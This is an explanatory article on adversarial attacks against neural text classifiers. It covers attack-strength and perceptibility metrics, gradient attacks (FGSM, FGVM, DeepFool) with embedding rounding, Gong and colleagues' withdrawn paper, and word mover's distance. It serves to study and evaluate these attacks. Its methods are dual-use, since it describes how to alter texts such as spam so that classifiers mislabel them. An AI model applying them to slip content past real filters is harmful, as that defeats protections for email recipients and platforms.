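# The trade-off between attack strength and perceptibility in adversarial text

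## What do strength and perceptibility mean for an attack on a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or legitimate for an email. An adversarial text is a document that someone has altered so that the classifier gives it a wrong label, although its true label should not have changed. The strength of an attack is how reliably it produces wrong labels. Its perceptibility is how noticeable the change is to a reader, whether as altered meaning, odd wording or tampering. A spammer who alters an email wants it to get past the filter and look ordinary to the recipient. These aims conflict because changing more words usually makes the filter easier to fool but the message odder.

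Research on such attacks began with images. In the standard example, retold by Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) in *Elephant in the Room*, faint noise added to a picture of a panda leads an image classifier to label it a gibbon with high confidence, while people still see a panda. In January 2018 Gong and colleagues proposed adapting the image methods to text in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*. They reported altered texts that differed from the originals by only a few words, and they judged quality by word mover's distance, which measures how far a document's words have moved in meaning. They withdrew the paper two days after posting it, commenting that it lacked "some crucial details" and that a full version would follow. Other researchers ran its methods anyway, so its claims can be checked.

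### What the attacker works with

The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which need each word represented as numbers. A word embedding is a list of numbers (300 of them in one widely used set) that represents a word as a point in space, with related words close together. The network uses a document's embeddings to compute a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label.

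Developers train the network by adjusting its parameters to lower the value of a loss function over many examples. This value, called the loss, is low when the network confidently gives the correct label and high when it does not. An attacker changes the input to raise the loss, without changing the parameters.

For each number in an embedding, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that number changed slightly, so it shows which way to change the number to raise the loss. Suppose a word's embedding had only three numbers and the gradient there were (0.4, −1.0, 0). Raising the first number by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.004, lowering the second by 0.01 would raise it by about 0.01, and small changes to the third would make almost no difference. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*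 that this calculation works only on embeddings, not on words, so a gradient attack on text needs an extra step to turn the result back into words.

To compute gradients, the attacker must also know the network's structure and parameters, which researchers call white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit texts and see the output, which may include scores or only the winning label. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), whose black-box attack *LBA* needs only labels, argue that label-only access is the realistic case, since most commercial services do not return scores. These services also charge for queries, and submitting many near-identical texts may give the attacker away.

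### Counting wrong labels and changed words

Two numbers describe an attack's strength. Accuracy under attack is the share of all attacked documents that the classifier still labels correctly, so a lower value means a stronger attack. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that the attack turns wrong. The simplest measure of visible change is the perturbation rate, *n*/*L*, where *n* is the number of changed words and *L* is the document's length in words.

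*What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for TextAttack, an open-source library of text attacks, gives an example in which an attack introduces small misspellings into film reviews to fool a classifier. The classifier labels 157 of 200 reviews correctly before the attack. The attack makes it mislabel 128 of those and fails on the other 29.

- Attack success rate: 128/157 = 81.5%
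- Accuracy under attack: 29/200 = 14.5%
- Perturbation rate: the reviews average about 19 words, and a 19-word review with three changed words has a rate of 3/19, or 15.8% (the average over the successful attacks was 15.5%)

The two measures of strength have different denominators. The 43 reviews that the classifier got wrong before the attack count against its accuracy under attack but are excluded from the success rate. A poor classifier can therefore have low accuracy under attack even if the attack succeeds on few reviews.

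The perturbation rate is averaged over successful attacks, which can make a weak attack look subtler than it is. A weak attack tends to succeed only on easy texts, which need few changes, so its average can be low for that reason alone. Leaving out failed attempts is still sensible, because those that barely changed the text would also make an attack look gentler than it is.

### Dense and sparse changes

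Image attacks measure change with norms, which are ways of giving a list of numbers a single size. If an attack adds a change δ to the input, four norms are in common use. The ℓ0 norm counts the entries of δ that are not zero (strictly it is not a norm, but the name has stuck). The ℓ1 norm adds up the entries, ignoring minus signs. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squares. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single entry, again ignoring its sign. Here are two changes to an input of four numbers:

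| Change δ | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, −4, 0) | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Which change is smaller depends on the norm. The change in the upper row, which leaves half the entries alone and moves the rest a long way, is smaller under ℓ0 and ℓ1. The change in the lower row, which moves every entry a little, is smaller under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) group the norms the same way in *Adversarial Frontiers*, a study of image attacks. They associate ℓ2 and ℓ∞ with dense perturbations, which are spread across the input, and ℓ0 and ℓ1 with sparse ones. They warn that a model robust to dense perturbations may be much weaker against sparse ones.

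The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one of the best-known image attacks, is dense, meaning that it changes every number in the input that has a nonzero gradient. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019), FGSM caps the ℓ∞ norm of the change at ε and raises the loss as fast as that cap permits. It does this by moving each of those numbers up or down by exactly ε. A tiny shift of shade in every pixel of an image can escape the eye, but in a text the same method puts every word at risk of replacement.

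The natural unit for measuring changes to a text is the word position, because replacing one word can alter all 300 numbers of its embedding, but the reader sees only one change. *TextHacker* (2022), a black-box attack, therefore restricts each step of its search to texts that differ from the current one in at most a set number of words. This is an ℓ0 limit on words. Dividing the number of changed words by the document's length gives the perturbation rate.

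### Why a text is not an image

The panda example depends on features of images that text does not share. An attacker can make a pixel very slightly brighter but can't change the word "good" by a similarly small amount, because a slightly altered embedding generally doesn't correspond to any word.

Visibility is another difference. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) observe in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. A reader who compares the versions will always find the change, so an attacker can only hope that it does not matter or arouse suspicion. That depends on the setting, because the same sentence might pass in a kindergartner's homework but stand out in an academic paper.

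A small edit can also change what a text means. Deleting "not" can reverse a review, whereas altering one pixel does not turn an image of a cat into one of another animal. The true label may change along with the predicted one, in which case the classifier has made no mistake.

In one example from Morris and colleagues, changing "film" to "films" in the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" flips a classifier's label from negative to positive. The altered sentence is still grammatical and still advises skipping the film, so the new label is wrong. In another example, an attack flipped a favourable review's label from positive to negative by replacing "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic" with "sappy", among other changes. Most readers would probably agree with the new label, but a success rate counts both attacks as successes.

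For images, Xu and colleagues say, a good adversarial example has to fool the classifier and look similar to the original. For text they set four criteria:

- it fools the classifier;
- it stays similar to the original;
- it reads fluently;
- it keeps its original label.

Attacks on images meet the last two requirements more or less automatically. If an attack on a sentiment classifier didn't have to preserve the text's true label, it would be trivial, since one could swap "amazing" for "awful".

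Accuracy under attack and success rate measure only whether the text fools the classifier. Perturbation rate and word mover's distance indicate how similar the altered text is to the original. Fluency needs a separate measure, such as the probability a language model assigns to the sentence. Xu and colleagues hold that only human judges can tell whether the original label still applies. An attack can therefore score well on every automatic measure and still produce texts that are useless as adversarial examples.

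### Strength against visible change

Liu and colleagues show the trade-off between strength and perceptibility on four film reviews. Their attack kept replacing words to lower the classifier's score for the correct label. As that score fell, the number of replaced words rose quickly, and the altered reviews became less similar to the originals.

Plotting an attack's success rate against the limit on changed words gives a curve. For example, if an attack is run on five correctly classified reviews of 20 words each, it might need to change one word in each of two reviews, three words in another and six in another, and fail on the last however many words it changes. Its success rate is then 40% with a limit of 5% of words (one word), 60% at 15%, and 80% at 30% and above. Scionis and colleagues draw the same kind of curve for images, but they plot the classifier's remaining accuracy, which falls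 as the success rate rises. They add that the change an attack finds may not be the smallest one that works, so the curve depends on the quality of the search as well as on the classifier.

Two attacks can be compared on strength and perceptibility together by using dominance. One attack dominates another if it is at least as strong and no more perceptible, and better on at least one of the two. Liu and colleagues build their attack around a version of this relation, which they apply to candidate texts. They compare how well each candidate fools the classifier and how few words it replaces, and use similarity of meaning to break ties.

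Sometimes one attack clearly dominates another. Morris and colleagues ran two search procedures against the same classifier, with the same rules about which replacements were acceptable. A greedy search, which replaces words one at a time in order of importance, succeeded on 91.1% of texts and changed 18.9% of the words. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and selects from a population of candidate texts, succeeded on 95.0% and changed 17.2%. The genetic search dominates, though it needed about 3,200 queries per text compared with 77 for the greedy search, and neither axis includes query count. When they tightened the rules, the greedy search changed only 11.1% of the words but succeeded on just 10.6% of texts. Neither greedy result dominates the other, because the first is far stronger but changes more words.

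The result of comparing two attacks can also depend on the dataset. *PivotAttack* (2026) compares its method with LimeAttack, an earlier attack, on five datasets. On three of them, PivotAttack succeeds more often and changes fewer words. On the other two, which consist of short film-review sentences, it succeeds more often but changes more words. On one of these two, PivotAttack has a success rate of 51.5% and a perturbation rate of 6.0%, while LimeAttack has a success rate of 48.8% and a perturbation rate of 5.1%.

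When neither point dominates, the points alone often cannot settle the matter. Take two invented attacks. Attack A has a success rate of 60% when it may change up to 5% of the words, and attack B has 80% when it may change up to 15%. Now run each at the other's limit. B manages 45% at the 5% limit, while A's result at 15% might come out in either of two ways:

| Limit on changed words | Attack B | Attack A, if it keeps improving | Attack A, if it levels off |
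|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 60% | 60% |
| 15% | 80% | 88% | 65% |

If A keeps improving as the limit rises, it is the better attack at both limits, and B looked stronger only because it was allowed more changes. If A levels off, the curves cross somewhere between 5% and 15%, and the better choice depends on how much change the attacker can make. The two original figures are consistent with either case.

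Even if one attack's point dominates another's, the other attack may do better at a higher limit. Suppose A had a success rate of 70% at a limit of 5%, and B had 60% at a limit of 8%. A would then be ahead at every limit from 5% to 8%, because allowing more changes cannot lower the success rate of a competent search. But B might still overtake A at 20%.

Such crossings occur in practice, at least for images. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) compared four classifiers trained to withstand attack. One had the lowest error (38%) under the smallest perturbations they tabulated and the highest (92%) under the largest. This example ranks classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to attacks. Because curves can cross, Scionis and colleagues rank attacks by the area under the whole curve.

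Researchers rarely plot the full curve of strength against perceptibility for text attacks. It takes less work to hold one side of the trade-off fixed and compare attacks on the other. Xu and colleagues tune each attack until the classifier's accuracy falls to roughly the same level, then compare the quality of the texts. Morris and colleagues fix the rules on acceptable changes and compare success rates.

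## How does a gradient attack produce a changed text?

An attacker needs to produce actual text, but adding gradient noise to a word's embedding almost never produces the embedding of another word. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) added such noise in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. Because the results matched no words, they did not present them as attacks and used them only as harder training examples, which made the classifier more accurate on ordinary texts.

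### Gradient noise on characters

*Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) began by applying FGSM directly to a classifier that reads text one character at a time. The classifier was trained on 560,000 entries from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, in 14 classes such as company, building and film. It correctly labelled a description of a Suzuki motorcycle as a means of transportation. FGSM changed the label to company, but it also turned most of the spaces into letters, so that the text began "bgaaeaTheaSuzukicDR-Z400aisaaadualepurposec". Changing only the characters with the largest gradients gave "afdual purboce matorcyclebmaaufacturea", which a reader can decipher with effort but would not take for normal writing.

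This classifier represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the character (third place for "c", for example). Any two different characters are equally far apart, so none has a near neighbour that could serve as a subtle replacement, which helps explain the result.

Liang and colleagues then used the gradient only to find the phrases that mattered most to the classifier. They edited the text by inserting phrases typical of another class, introducing misspellings and deleting inessential words. Adding the word "historic" to a description of Uganda's stock exchange changed the label from company (99.7% confidence) to building (88.6%). The edited texts are readable, but some of the edits took human effort, such as searching the web for a fact that contained the right words or making one up.

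### Embed, perturb, round

The method in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods* works on whole words and needs no human editing. It has three steps:

1. **Embed.** Look up the embedding of each word. With 300-number embeddings, the text "wait for the video" becomes a table of four rows and 300 columns, or 1,200 numbers.
2. **Perturb.** Compute the gradient and add noise to the table, using an attack designed for images.
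3. **Round.** For each row, find the vocabulary word with the closest embedding and write that word down.

The third step, nearest-neighbour reconstruction, always produces real vocabulary entries, but it can undo the attack, so the attacker has to run the classifier again on the finished text.

In *On the Machine Illusion*, the slides for a doctoral proposal, Gong (2018) lists two assumptions behind the method. The first is that the embedding space preserves relations of meaning, which would make the closest word a reasonable substitute. The second is that important features get more noise, which would make the words that matter most to the classifier the most likely to change. Whether the second assumption holds depends on which image attack generates the noise.

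### FGSM and FGVM

Let *z* be the table of embeddings written out as one long list of numbers, *y* the correct label, θ the network's parameters and *J*(θ, *z*, *y*) the loss. The gradient ∇*J* has one number for each entry of *z*. In FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for images, the perturbed input *z*′ is

*z*′ = *z* + ε · sign(∇*J*)

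Here "sign" replaces each number in the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, and the noise scale ε caps the ℓ∞ norm of the change.

FGVM uses the gradient itself instead of its signs:

*z*′ = *z* + ε · ∇*J*

Entries with large gradients now move further than the rest. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes that this doesn't limit the change to any one pixel, so parts of an image can change a lot. The ℓ2 norm suits FGVM because, among all changes of the same straight-line length, the one along the gradient gives the largest estimated rise in the loss.

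In this formula, the change is ε times as long as the gradient, so the same ε changes some documents less than others. The gradient tends to be small when the classifier is very confident, which makes the change small too. Miyato and colleagues avoid this by dividing the gradient by its ℓ2 norm, so that every change is exactly ε long.

An invented example shows how differently the two methods spread noise. Suppose the text is "fine film" and each word's embedding has only two numbers. The gradient is (−0.7, 0.7) for "fine" and (0.1, −0.1) for "film", so "fine" matters seven times as much as "film". Setting ε to 0.5 for FGSM and 1 for FGVM gives both changes an ℓ2 norm of 1.

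| | FGSM | FGVM |
|---|---|---|
| Change to "fine" | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.7, 0.7) |
| Change to "film" | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.1, −0.1) |
| Distance "fine" moves | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Distance "film" moves | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Largest change to one number (ℓ∞) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Estimated rise in loss | 0.8 | 1.0 |

FGVM moves the important word much further than the unimportant one, as Gong's assumption requires. FGSM moves both by the same distance, because it moves every word by ε times the square root of the number of entries in the embedding (about 17.3ε for 300 entries), unless some of the word's gradient entries are exactly zero. Whether a word changes under FGSM therefore depends largely on how close its neighbours are and in which direction they lie, so an unimportant word with close neighbours may change while an important but isolated one stays the same.

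### DeepFool

With FGSM and FGVM, the attacker has to choose the noise scale in advance. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead estimates how far each input is from the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one label to another, and moves the input about that far.

Take two classes first. Let *f*(*z*) be a score that is positive for one label and negative for the other, so that the boundary is where *f*(*z*) = 0. DeepFool pretends that the score is linear around the current point and takes the shortest step to the place where this linear version reaches zero:

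*r* = −*f*(*z*) · ∇*f*(*z*) / ‖∇*f*(*z*)‖²

In this formula, *r* is the step, ∇*f*(*z*) is the gradient of the score and ‖·‖ is the ℓ2 norm. The step's length is the size of the score divided by the fastest rate at which the score can fall. If the score is 2 and falls by 4 for each unit moved in the steepest direction, the boundary is an estimated 0.5 units away.

A neural network's score is not linear, so the estimate is usually slightly wrong. DeepFool therefore recomputes the gradient at the new point, takes another step, and repeats this until the label changes. The total perturbation is the sum of the steps.

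These steps can also end on the boundary without crossing it. To push the input across, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total perturbation by 1 + η. They set η, the overshoot, to 0.02, which lengthens the perturbation by 2%.

With more than two classes, there is a boundary between the current label and each of the others. Let *f*ₖ be the score for another class *k* and *f*꜀ the score for the current label *c*. The estimated distance to the boundary with class *k* is

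|*f*ₖ − *f*꜀| / ‖∇*f*ₖ − ∇*f*꜀‖

and DeepFool steps towards the boundary for which this is smallest. The runner-up class is not always the easiest target. Suppose one class trails by 2 points and the gap closes at 1 point per unit moved, while another trails by 3 points and the gap closes at 2. The boundaries are 2 and 1.5 units away, so DeepFool heads for the class that trails by more.

The standard version of DeepFool keeps the perturbation's ℓ2 norm small, and variants do the same for other norms, including ℓ∞. DeepFool does not guarantee the smallest possible perturbation, but on images its perturbations are much smaller than FGSM's. Against the image classifier GoogLeNet, the ℓ2 norm of DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 norm. FGSM's averaged 4.7%, with ε set just high enough to fool the classifier on 90% of images.

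Part of that gap comes from how the methods were compared. The comparison measures noise by the ℓ2 norm, which DeepFool minimises, while FGSM is suited to ℓ∞. FGSM also used one ε for all images, so those that were easy to attack got more noise than they needed. DeepFool is more precise but slower, taking 800 milliseconds per image compared with 80 for FGSM.

For a linear classifier with two classes, DeepFool moves the input in the same direction as FGVM, and only the distance differs. If the boundary lies 0.5 units from "fine film", DeepFool without overshoot moves "fine" by 0.49 and "film" by 0.07, half as far as FGVM moves them in the table.

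### What rounding does to the noise

Gong and colleagues describe the rounding as a strong denoising step. If a perturbed embedding is still closer to its original word than to any other, rounding restores that word and removes the noise. This is certain if the embedding has moved less than half the distance between the original word's embedding and its nearest neighbour. Beyond that point, the word may change, depending on the direction of the move.

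Suppose that "fine" and "film" are each 1.2 units from their nearest neighbours, so that rounding undoes any move shorter than 0.6. The attacks then end differently:

- FGVM may replace "fine", which moved 0.99, but "film" moved only 0.14 and comes back unchanged.
- FGSM may replace both words, since each moved 0.71.
- DeepFool with an overshoot of 0.02 moves "fine" by 0.50. Rounding restores the original text, and the attack fails even though the perturbed embeddings had crossed the boundary.

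If the overshoot were 1, DeepFool would move "fine" by 0.99, as far as FGVM does, and might replace the word. An overshoot that is large enough for images can therefore be far too small for text.

This is how dense noise can yield a text with only a few changed words. But rounding also removes much of what makes the noise effective. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the success of image attacks to many tiny changes adding up. If a linear model has *n* inputs with weights of average size *m*, FGSM shifts its output by ε*mn*, so even a very small ε has a large effect when there are enough inputs. Text also has many inputs. The IMDB film reviews that Miyato and colleagues used averaged 239 words, or 71,700 numbers with 300-number embeddings. But rounding treats each word separately and wipes out the small changes, so the attack must fool the classifier with only the few words that did change.

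Rounding picks the word whose embedding is closest to the perturbed one, whatever that word's effect on the loss. The replacement may therefore raise the loss less than the perturbed embedding did, or even lower it.

*Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018), by Sato and colleagues, deals with this by building the perturbation from directions that lead from one word to another. To produce a text, they replace only the word with the largest perturbation, choosing the replacement that matches its direction. In one example, changing "this" to "that" flips a classifier's label from negative to positive without altering the meaning. They report that earlier methods, whose perturbations could point in any direction, rarely produced such effective texts, though their own evidence is also a small number of examples.

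The closest word may also be a poor substitute, which seriously weakens the assumption that embeddings preserve meaning. When Miyato and colleagues looked up the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in their baseline model's embeddings, "bad" was among them. Both words can describe the same nouns, and embeddings learned from word use reflect this similarity. An attack that turns "a good film" into "a bad film" also changes the review's true label.

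### The experiments and their results

Gong and colleagues attacked convolutional classifiers, networks that scan a text with filters covering a few neighbouring words at a time. They used three datasets:

| Dataset | Texts | Classes | Accuracy before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2 | 87.87% |
| Reuters-2 | News reports | 2 | 98.54% |
| Reuters-5 | News reports | 5 | 87.01% |

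The standard IMDB dataset has 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews. The classifiers mislabel about one in eight texts on IMDB and Reuters-5 even without an attack.

The embeddings came from GloVe, a public collection that gives 300 numbers for each of about 2.2 million words. Finding the exact nearest neighbour of one perturbed embedding means comparing it with all 2.2 million word embeddings, or about 660 million pairs of numbers. For a 239-word review, that comes to about 158 billion pairs. Gong and colleagues instead used approximate nearest-neighbour search, which is much faster but can miss the closest word.

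The slides by Gong include one altered text from each dataset, all of which change the classifier's label:

- In an IMDB review, "sooooooo cliché" becomes "sooooooo TahitiNut" (0.5% of words changed).
- In a Reuters-2 headline, "TO OFFER SPECIAL DIVIDEND" becomes "TO OFFER OFFERS SHARES" (1.25%).
- In a Reuters-5 headline, "68 MLN STG", meaning 68 million pounds sterling, becomes "68 ARL STG" (0.77%).

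These changes affect very few words, which fits the claim in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods* that the altered texts differ from the originals by only a few words, but they are easy to spot. "TahitiNut" makes no sense in the sentence, and a vocabulary of 2.2 million entries can contain many such odd words, any of which can be the closest match. "ARL" could pass for a typing error in a financial headline, but the change removes the word for "million".

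The Reuters-2 headline also begins with "zulchzulu", apparently in place of the company's name, Southmark. The word appears both before and after the attack, so it doesn't count as a change. The conversion between words and embeddings seems to have garbled the name.

Gong and colleagues concluded that DeepFool produced the best texts and that FGVM did slightly better than FGSM. This order is plausible because DeepFool adjusts the size of the perturbation to each document, and FGVM concentrates its noise on the words that matter, while FGSM spreads it evenly. But they based the ranking on selected examples, which can show how well a method can do but not how often it does that well.

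### After the withdrawal

When Gong and colleagues withdrew the paper in January 2018, they did not say which "crucial details" it lacked, and the full version they promised never appeared on the paper's record.

Gong kept working on the method, and the proposal slides from April 2018 present the same three steps. They also list three remaining tasks: find a suitable measure of text quality, find a way to control the quality of the altered texts, and test whether the texts also fool other classifiers. The withdrawn paper's abstract had reported an empirical link between word mover's distance and quality. Three months later, Gong listed word mover's distance as one candidate measure alongside language-model scores, which suggests the question was still open.

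The closest thing to a fuller version is Gong's (2019) doctoral dissertation, *On the Machine Illusion*, which has the same title as the slides. Gong again describes the altered texts as high-quality but concedes that "we do not have explicit control over the semantics and syntax". The method lacks this control because no step checks whether a replacement keeps the meaning or fits the grammar.

The survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019), however, judged the texts less readable than those of Sato and colleagues. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) objected that the method treats all words as equally vulnerable and replaces every one with its nearest neighbour, which produces "word-salad".

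That criticism is partly wrong. The method searches for the nearest neighbour of every perturbed embedding, but the nearest neighbour is often the original word, and Gong's three examples change at most 1.25% of the words. The criticism applies much better to FGSM at a high noise scale, because every word's embedding moves equally far and many words may change at once.

Others tested the method despite the withdrawal. *TextBugger* (2018) implemented both FGSM and DeepFool with nearest-neighbour search as baselines for its own attack. The researchers who took these measurements had no stake in making the method look good, but they did have a competing attack to promote.

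## What does word mover's distance measure when words are replaced?

Word mover's distance (WMD) depends on both how many words are replaced and how far apart the old and new words are in the embedding space. The perturbation rate counts every replacement equally, so changing "film" to "films" raises it as much as changing "cliché" to "TahitiNut". *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances* (Kusner, Sun and colleagues, 2015) introduced WMD to find documents on similar topics, and *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods* (Gong and colleagues) later used it to measure the quality of altered text.

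### Moving one document onto another

WMD treats a document as a set of weights placed at points in the embedding space. The weight of word *i* is its share of the document:

*d*ᵢ = (occurrences of word *i*) / (total number of words)

The weights in each document add up to 1. The travel cost *c*(*i*, *j*) is the straight-line distance between the embeddings of words *i* and *j*, and it is zero if *i* and *j* are the same word.

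A plan for turning one document into another specifies an amount *T*ᵢⱼ of weight that travels from each word *i* in the first document to each word *j* in the second. WMD is the cost of the cheapest plan:

WMD = minimum of Σ *T*ᵢⱼ · *c*(*i*, *j*), added up over all pairs of words

If *d*ᵢ and *d*′ⱼ are the weights in the first and second documents, the plan must meet three conditions:

- No amount *T*ᵢⱼ is negative.
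- The amounts that word *i* sends out add up to *d*ᵢ.
- The amounts that word *j* receives add up to *d*′ⱼ.

A word may split its weight among several words in the other text. Computing WMD is a transport problem, and WMD is a special case of the earth mover's distance, which is named after the task of moving piles of earth into holes with the least work.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate WMD by comparing "The President greets the press in Chicago" with other sentences. They first drop stop words (very common words such as "the" and "in"), which leaves four words with a weight of 0.25 each.

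| Other sentence | Cost of each move | WMD |
|---|---|---|
| Obama speaks to the media in Illinois | 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.20 + 0.18 | 1.07 |
| The band gave a concert in Japan | 0.49 + 0.42 + 0.44 + 0.28 | 1.63 |

Neither sentence contains any of the four words, so a count of shared words would put both equally far away. WMD puts the Obama sentence closer because its words are closer to those four. For example, "Illinois" is nearer to "Chicago" than "Japan" is.

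The shorter sentence "Obama speaks in Illinois" has a WMD of 1.30 from the President sentence. Each of its three remaining words has a weight of 1/3, but each word in the President sentence can receive only 1/4. The surplus has to move to the fourth word, which increases the distance. An attack that replaces words one for one creates no such surplus, because it keeps the number of words the same.

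### Cheaper lower bounds

Computing WMD exactly is slow for long texts, because the time grows roughly as *p*³ log *p*, where *p* is the number of distinct words in the documents. Kusner and colleagues therefore give two faster calculations whose results never exceed the true WMD.

The word centroid distance is the distance between the two documents' average embeddings, with each word weighted by its frequency. It is very fast to compute, but its value is usually far below the WMD.

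The relaxed WMD is the larger of two values, each calculated by dropping one of the two conditions on totals. If words in the second document no longer have to receive particular amounts, all the weight of each word in the first can move to the nearest word in the second. Dropping the other condition gives the same calculation in reverse. The relaxed WMD can't exceed WMD, because removing a condition can't increase the minimum total distance. Kusner and colleagues found that it was usually very close to the exact value.

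That finding concerns pairs of separate documents, and the relaxed version can badly underestimate the distance between a text and an altered copy. If an attack changes "good good awful" to "good awful awful", every word in either version also occurs in the other, so the relaxed WMD is zero in both directions. The exact WMD is a third of the distance between "good" and "awful".

### When an attack only replaces words

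Suppose that an attack replaces *n* of a document's *L* words. One permitted plan leaves the unchanged words where they are and moves each changed word's weight, 1/*L*, to its replacement. If the mean travel cost of the replacements is *c̄*, this plan costs (*n*/*L*) · *c̄*. WMD is the cost of the cheapest plan, so

WMD ≤ (*n*/*L*) · *c̄*

In words, WMD is at most the perturbation rate multiplied by the average distance between a changed word and its replacement.

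With only one replacement, the two sides are equal. Replacing a word at travel cost *c* shifts the document's average embedding by *c*/*L*, so WMD is at least *c*/*L* by the centroid bound and at most *c*/*L* by the plan above.

When an attack replaces several words, the plan with the shortest total distance may not pair each word with its replacement. If an attack changes "movie" to "actor" and "actress" to "film", both moves are fairly long. But WMD depends only on which words each version contains, so the shortest plan probably moves "movie" to "film" and "actress" to "actor".

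*Word Mover's Distance maths*, a discussion on the forum of the open-source text library Gensim, contains a small check of the formula. The distance is 0.691 between "cat" and "dog" and 0.740 between "piano" and "guitar". WMD is 0.716 between the two-word texts "cat guitar" and "dog piano". Both words change, so *n*/*L* is 1 and the formula gives the average of the two distances, 0.7155. This matches the WMD apart from rounding because no other pairing of the words has a smaller total distance.

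### Nine altered texts

Dividing WMD by *n*/*L* gives the average distance that each changed word travels under the cheapest plan. This equals the travel cost if only one word changed, and otherwise it is a lower limit on the mean travel cost. Gong and colleagues give both figures for nine altered texts, three from each attack:

| Attack | Dataset | Words changed | *n*/*L* | WMD | WMD ÷ (*n*/*L*) |
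|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | IMDB | 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0317 | 6.3 |
| DeepFool | Reuters-2 | 2 | 0.0125 | 0.0817 | 6.5 |
| DeepFool | Reuters-5 | 1 | 0.0077 | 0.0556 | 7.2 |
| FGVM | IMDB | 1 | 0.0027 | 0.0089 | 3.3 |
| FGVM | Reuters-2 | 12 | 0.0750 | 0.5851 | 7.8 |
| FGVM | Reuters-5 | 2 | 0.0153 | 0.1249 | 8.2 |
| FGSM | IMDB | 4 | 0.0930 | 0.3979 | 4.3 |
| FGSM | Reuters-2 | 14 | 0.1972 | 0.9414 | 4.8 |
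| FGSM | Reuters-5 | 11 | 0.1146 | 0.6628 | 5.8 |

WMD varies far more than the distance per word. The largest WMD in the table is 106 times the smallest. Between those two texts, the perturbation rate rises by a factor of 73 and the distance per word by a factor of only 1.45. Sorting the nine texts by WMD or by perturbation rate gives the same order, except for one neighbouring pair, and the two measures have a correlation of 0.97.

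Gong and colleagues acknowledged that in their experiments WMD was closely related to the share of changed words. They expected it to become more useful once they extended their method to paraphrases, insertions and deletions, which can change a text's length.

In these samples, FGSM changed many words and moved each a moderate distance, while DeepFool changed one or two and moved them further. On IMDB, the FGSM text has 18.6 times the perturbation rate of the DeepFool text but 12.6 times the WMD, because its words moved about two-thirds as far. Several FGSM replacements are closely related to the original words, such as "saying" for "said" and "July" for "June", while DeepFool replaced "cliché" with "TahitiNut", which is not closely related to it.

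However, the comparison may exaggerate this difference. Changing more words creates more chances for some other pairing to have a shorter total distance than pairing each word with its replacement, so the ratio may understate the true mean travel distance more for FGSM than for DeepFool.

The shortest distance, 3.3, is for FGVM changing a reviewer's rating from "4/10" to "7/10". The two ratings appear in similar contexts, which would explain why their embeddings are close, but replacing one with the other changes the reviewer's verdict.

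Rounding has little effect on the ratios. The most sensitive, 3.3, could be anywhere between 3.2 and 3.4. The sample is a much bigger problem, because it has only three texts per attack, Gong and colleagues chose which ones to print, and the attacks worked on different documents. FGVM's three ratios range from 3.3 to 8.2, which is wider than the range of the other two attacks together. The table is therefore only weak evidence about how far each attack typically moves words.

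### How much WMD adds to a word count

WMD would add nothing to a word count if all words were equally far apart. Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2022), in *Re-evaluating Word Mover's Distance*, make this precise. (The first author is not the Sato behind *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*.) They compare WMD with the normalised bag-of-words distance, which is the total difference between the two documents' word frequencies:

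Σ |*d*ᵢ − *d*′ᵢ|, added up over all words

They prove that this equals WMD if every pair of different words is exactly 2 units apart. When an attack replaces a word, the old word's frequency falls by 1/*L* and the new word's rises by 1/*L*, so each replacement adds 2/*L* to the total. With *n* replacements the distance is 2*n*/*L*, or twice the perturbation rate, unless some of the changes cancel out.

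Real embeddings are closer to equally spaced than one might expect. With 300 numbers per embedding, most pairs are nearly at right angles. If the embeddings also have the same length, most pairs of words are about equally far apart. Sato and colleagues plotted the distances that words travelled between similar documents and found one cluster at zero, for words that occur in both documents, and another around 1, for nearly all other words.

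For example, they put "Obama" at a distance of 1.174 from "President" and 1.342 from "band", which is unrelated but only 14% further away. A Gensim tutorial has a similar result for whole sentences. The WMD is 3.37 between the Obama and President sentences and 4.38, only 30% more, between the Obama sentence and "Oranges are my favorite fruit".

Sato and colleagues also measured the correlation between WMD and the bag-of-words distance across pairs of documents. A correlation of 1 would mean either distance could be calculated from the other with a linear formula.

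| Embedding | Datasets | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, 300 numbers per word | 8 | 0.837 | 0.979 |
| GloVe, 300 numbers per word | 7 | 0.715 | 0.959 |
| word2vec, reduced to 5 numbers per word | 8 | 0.299 | 0.611 |

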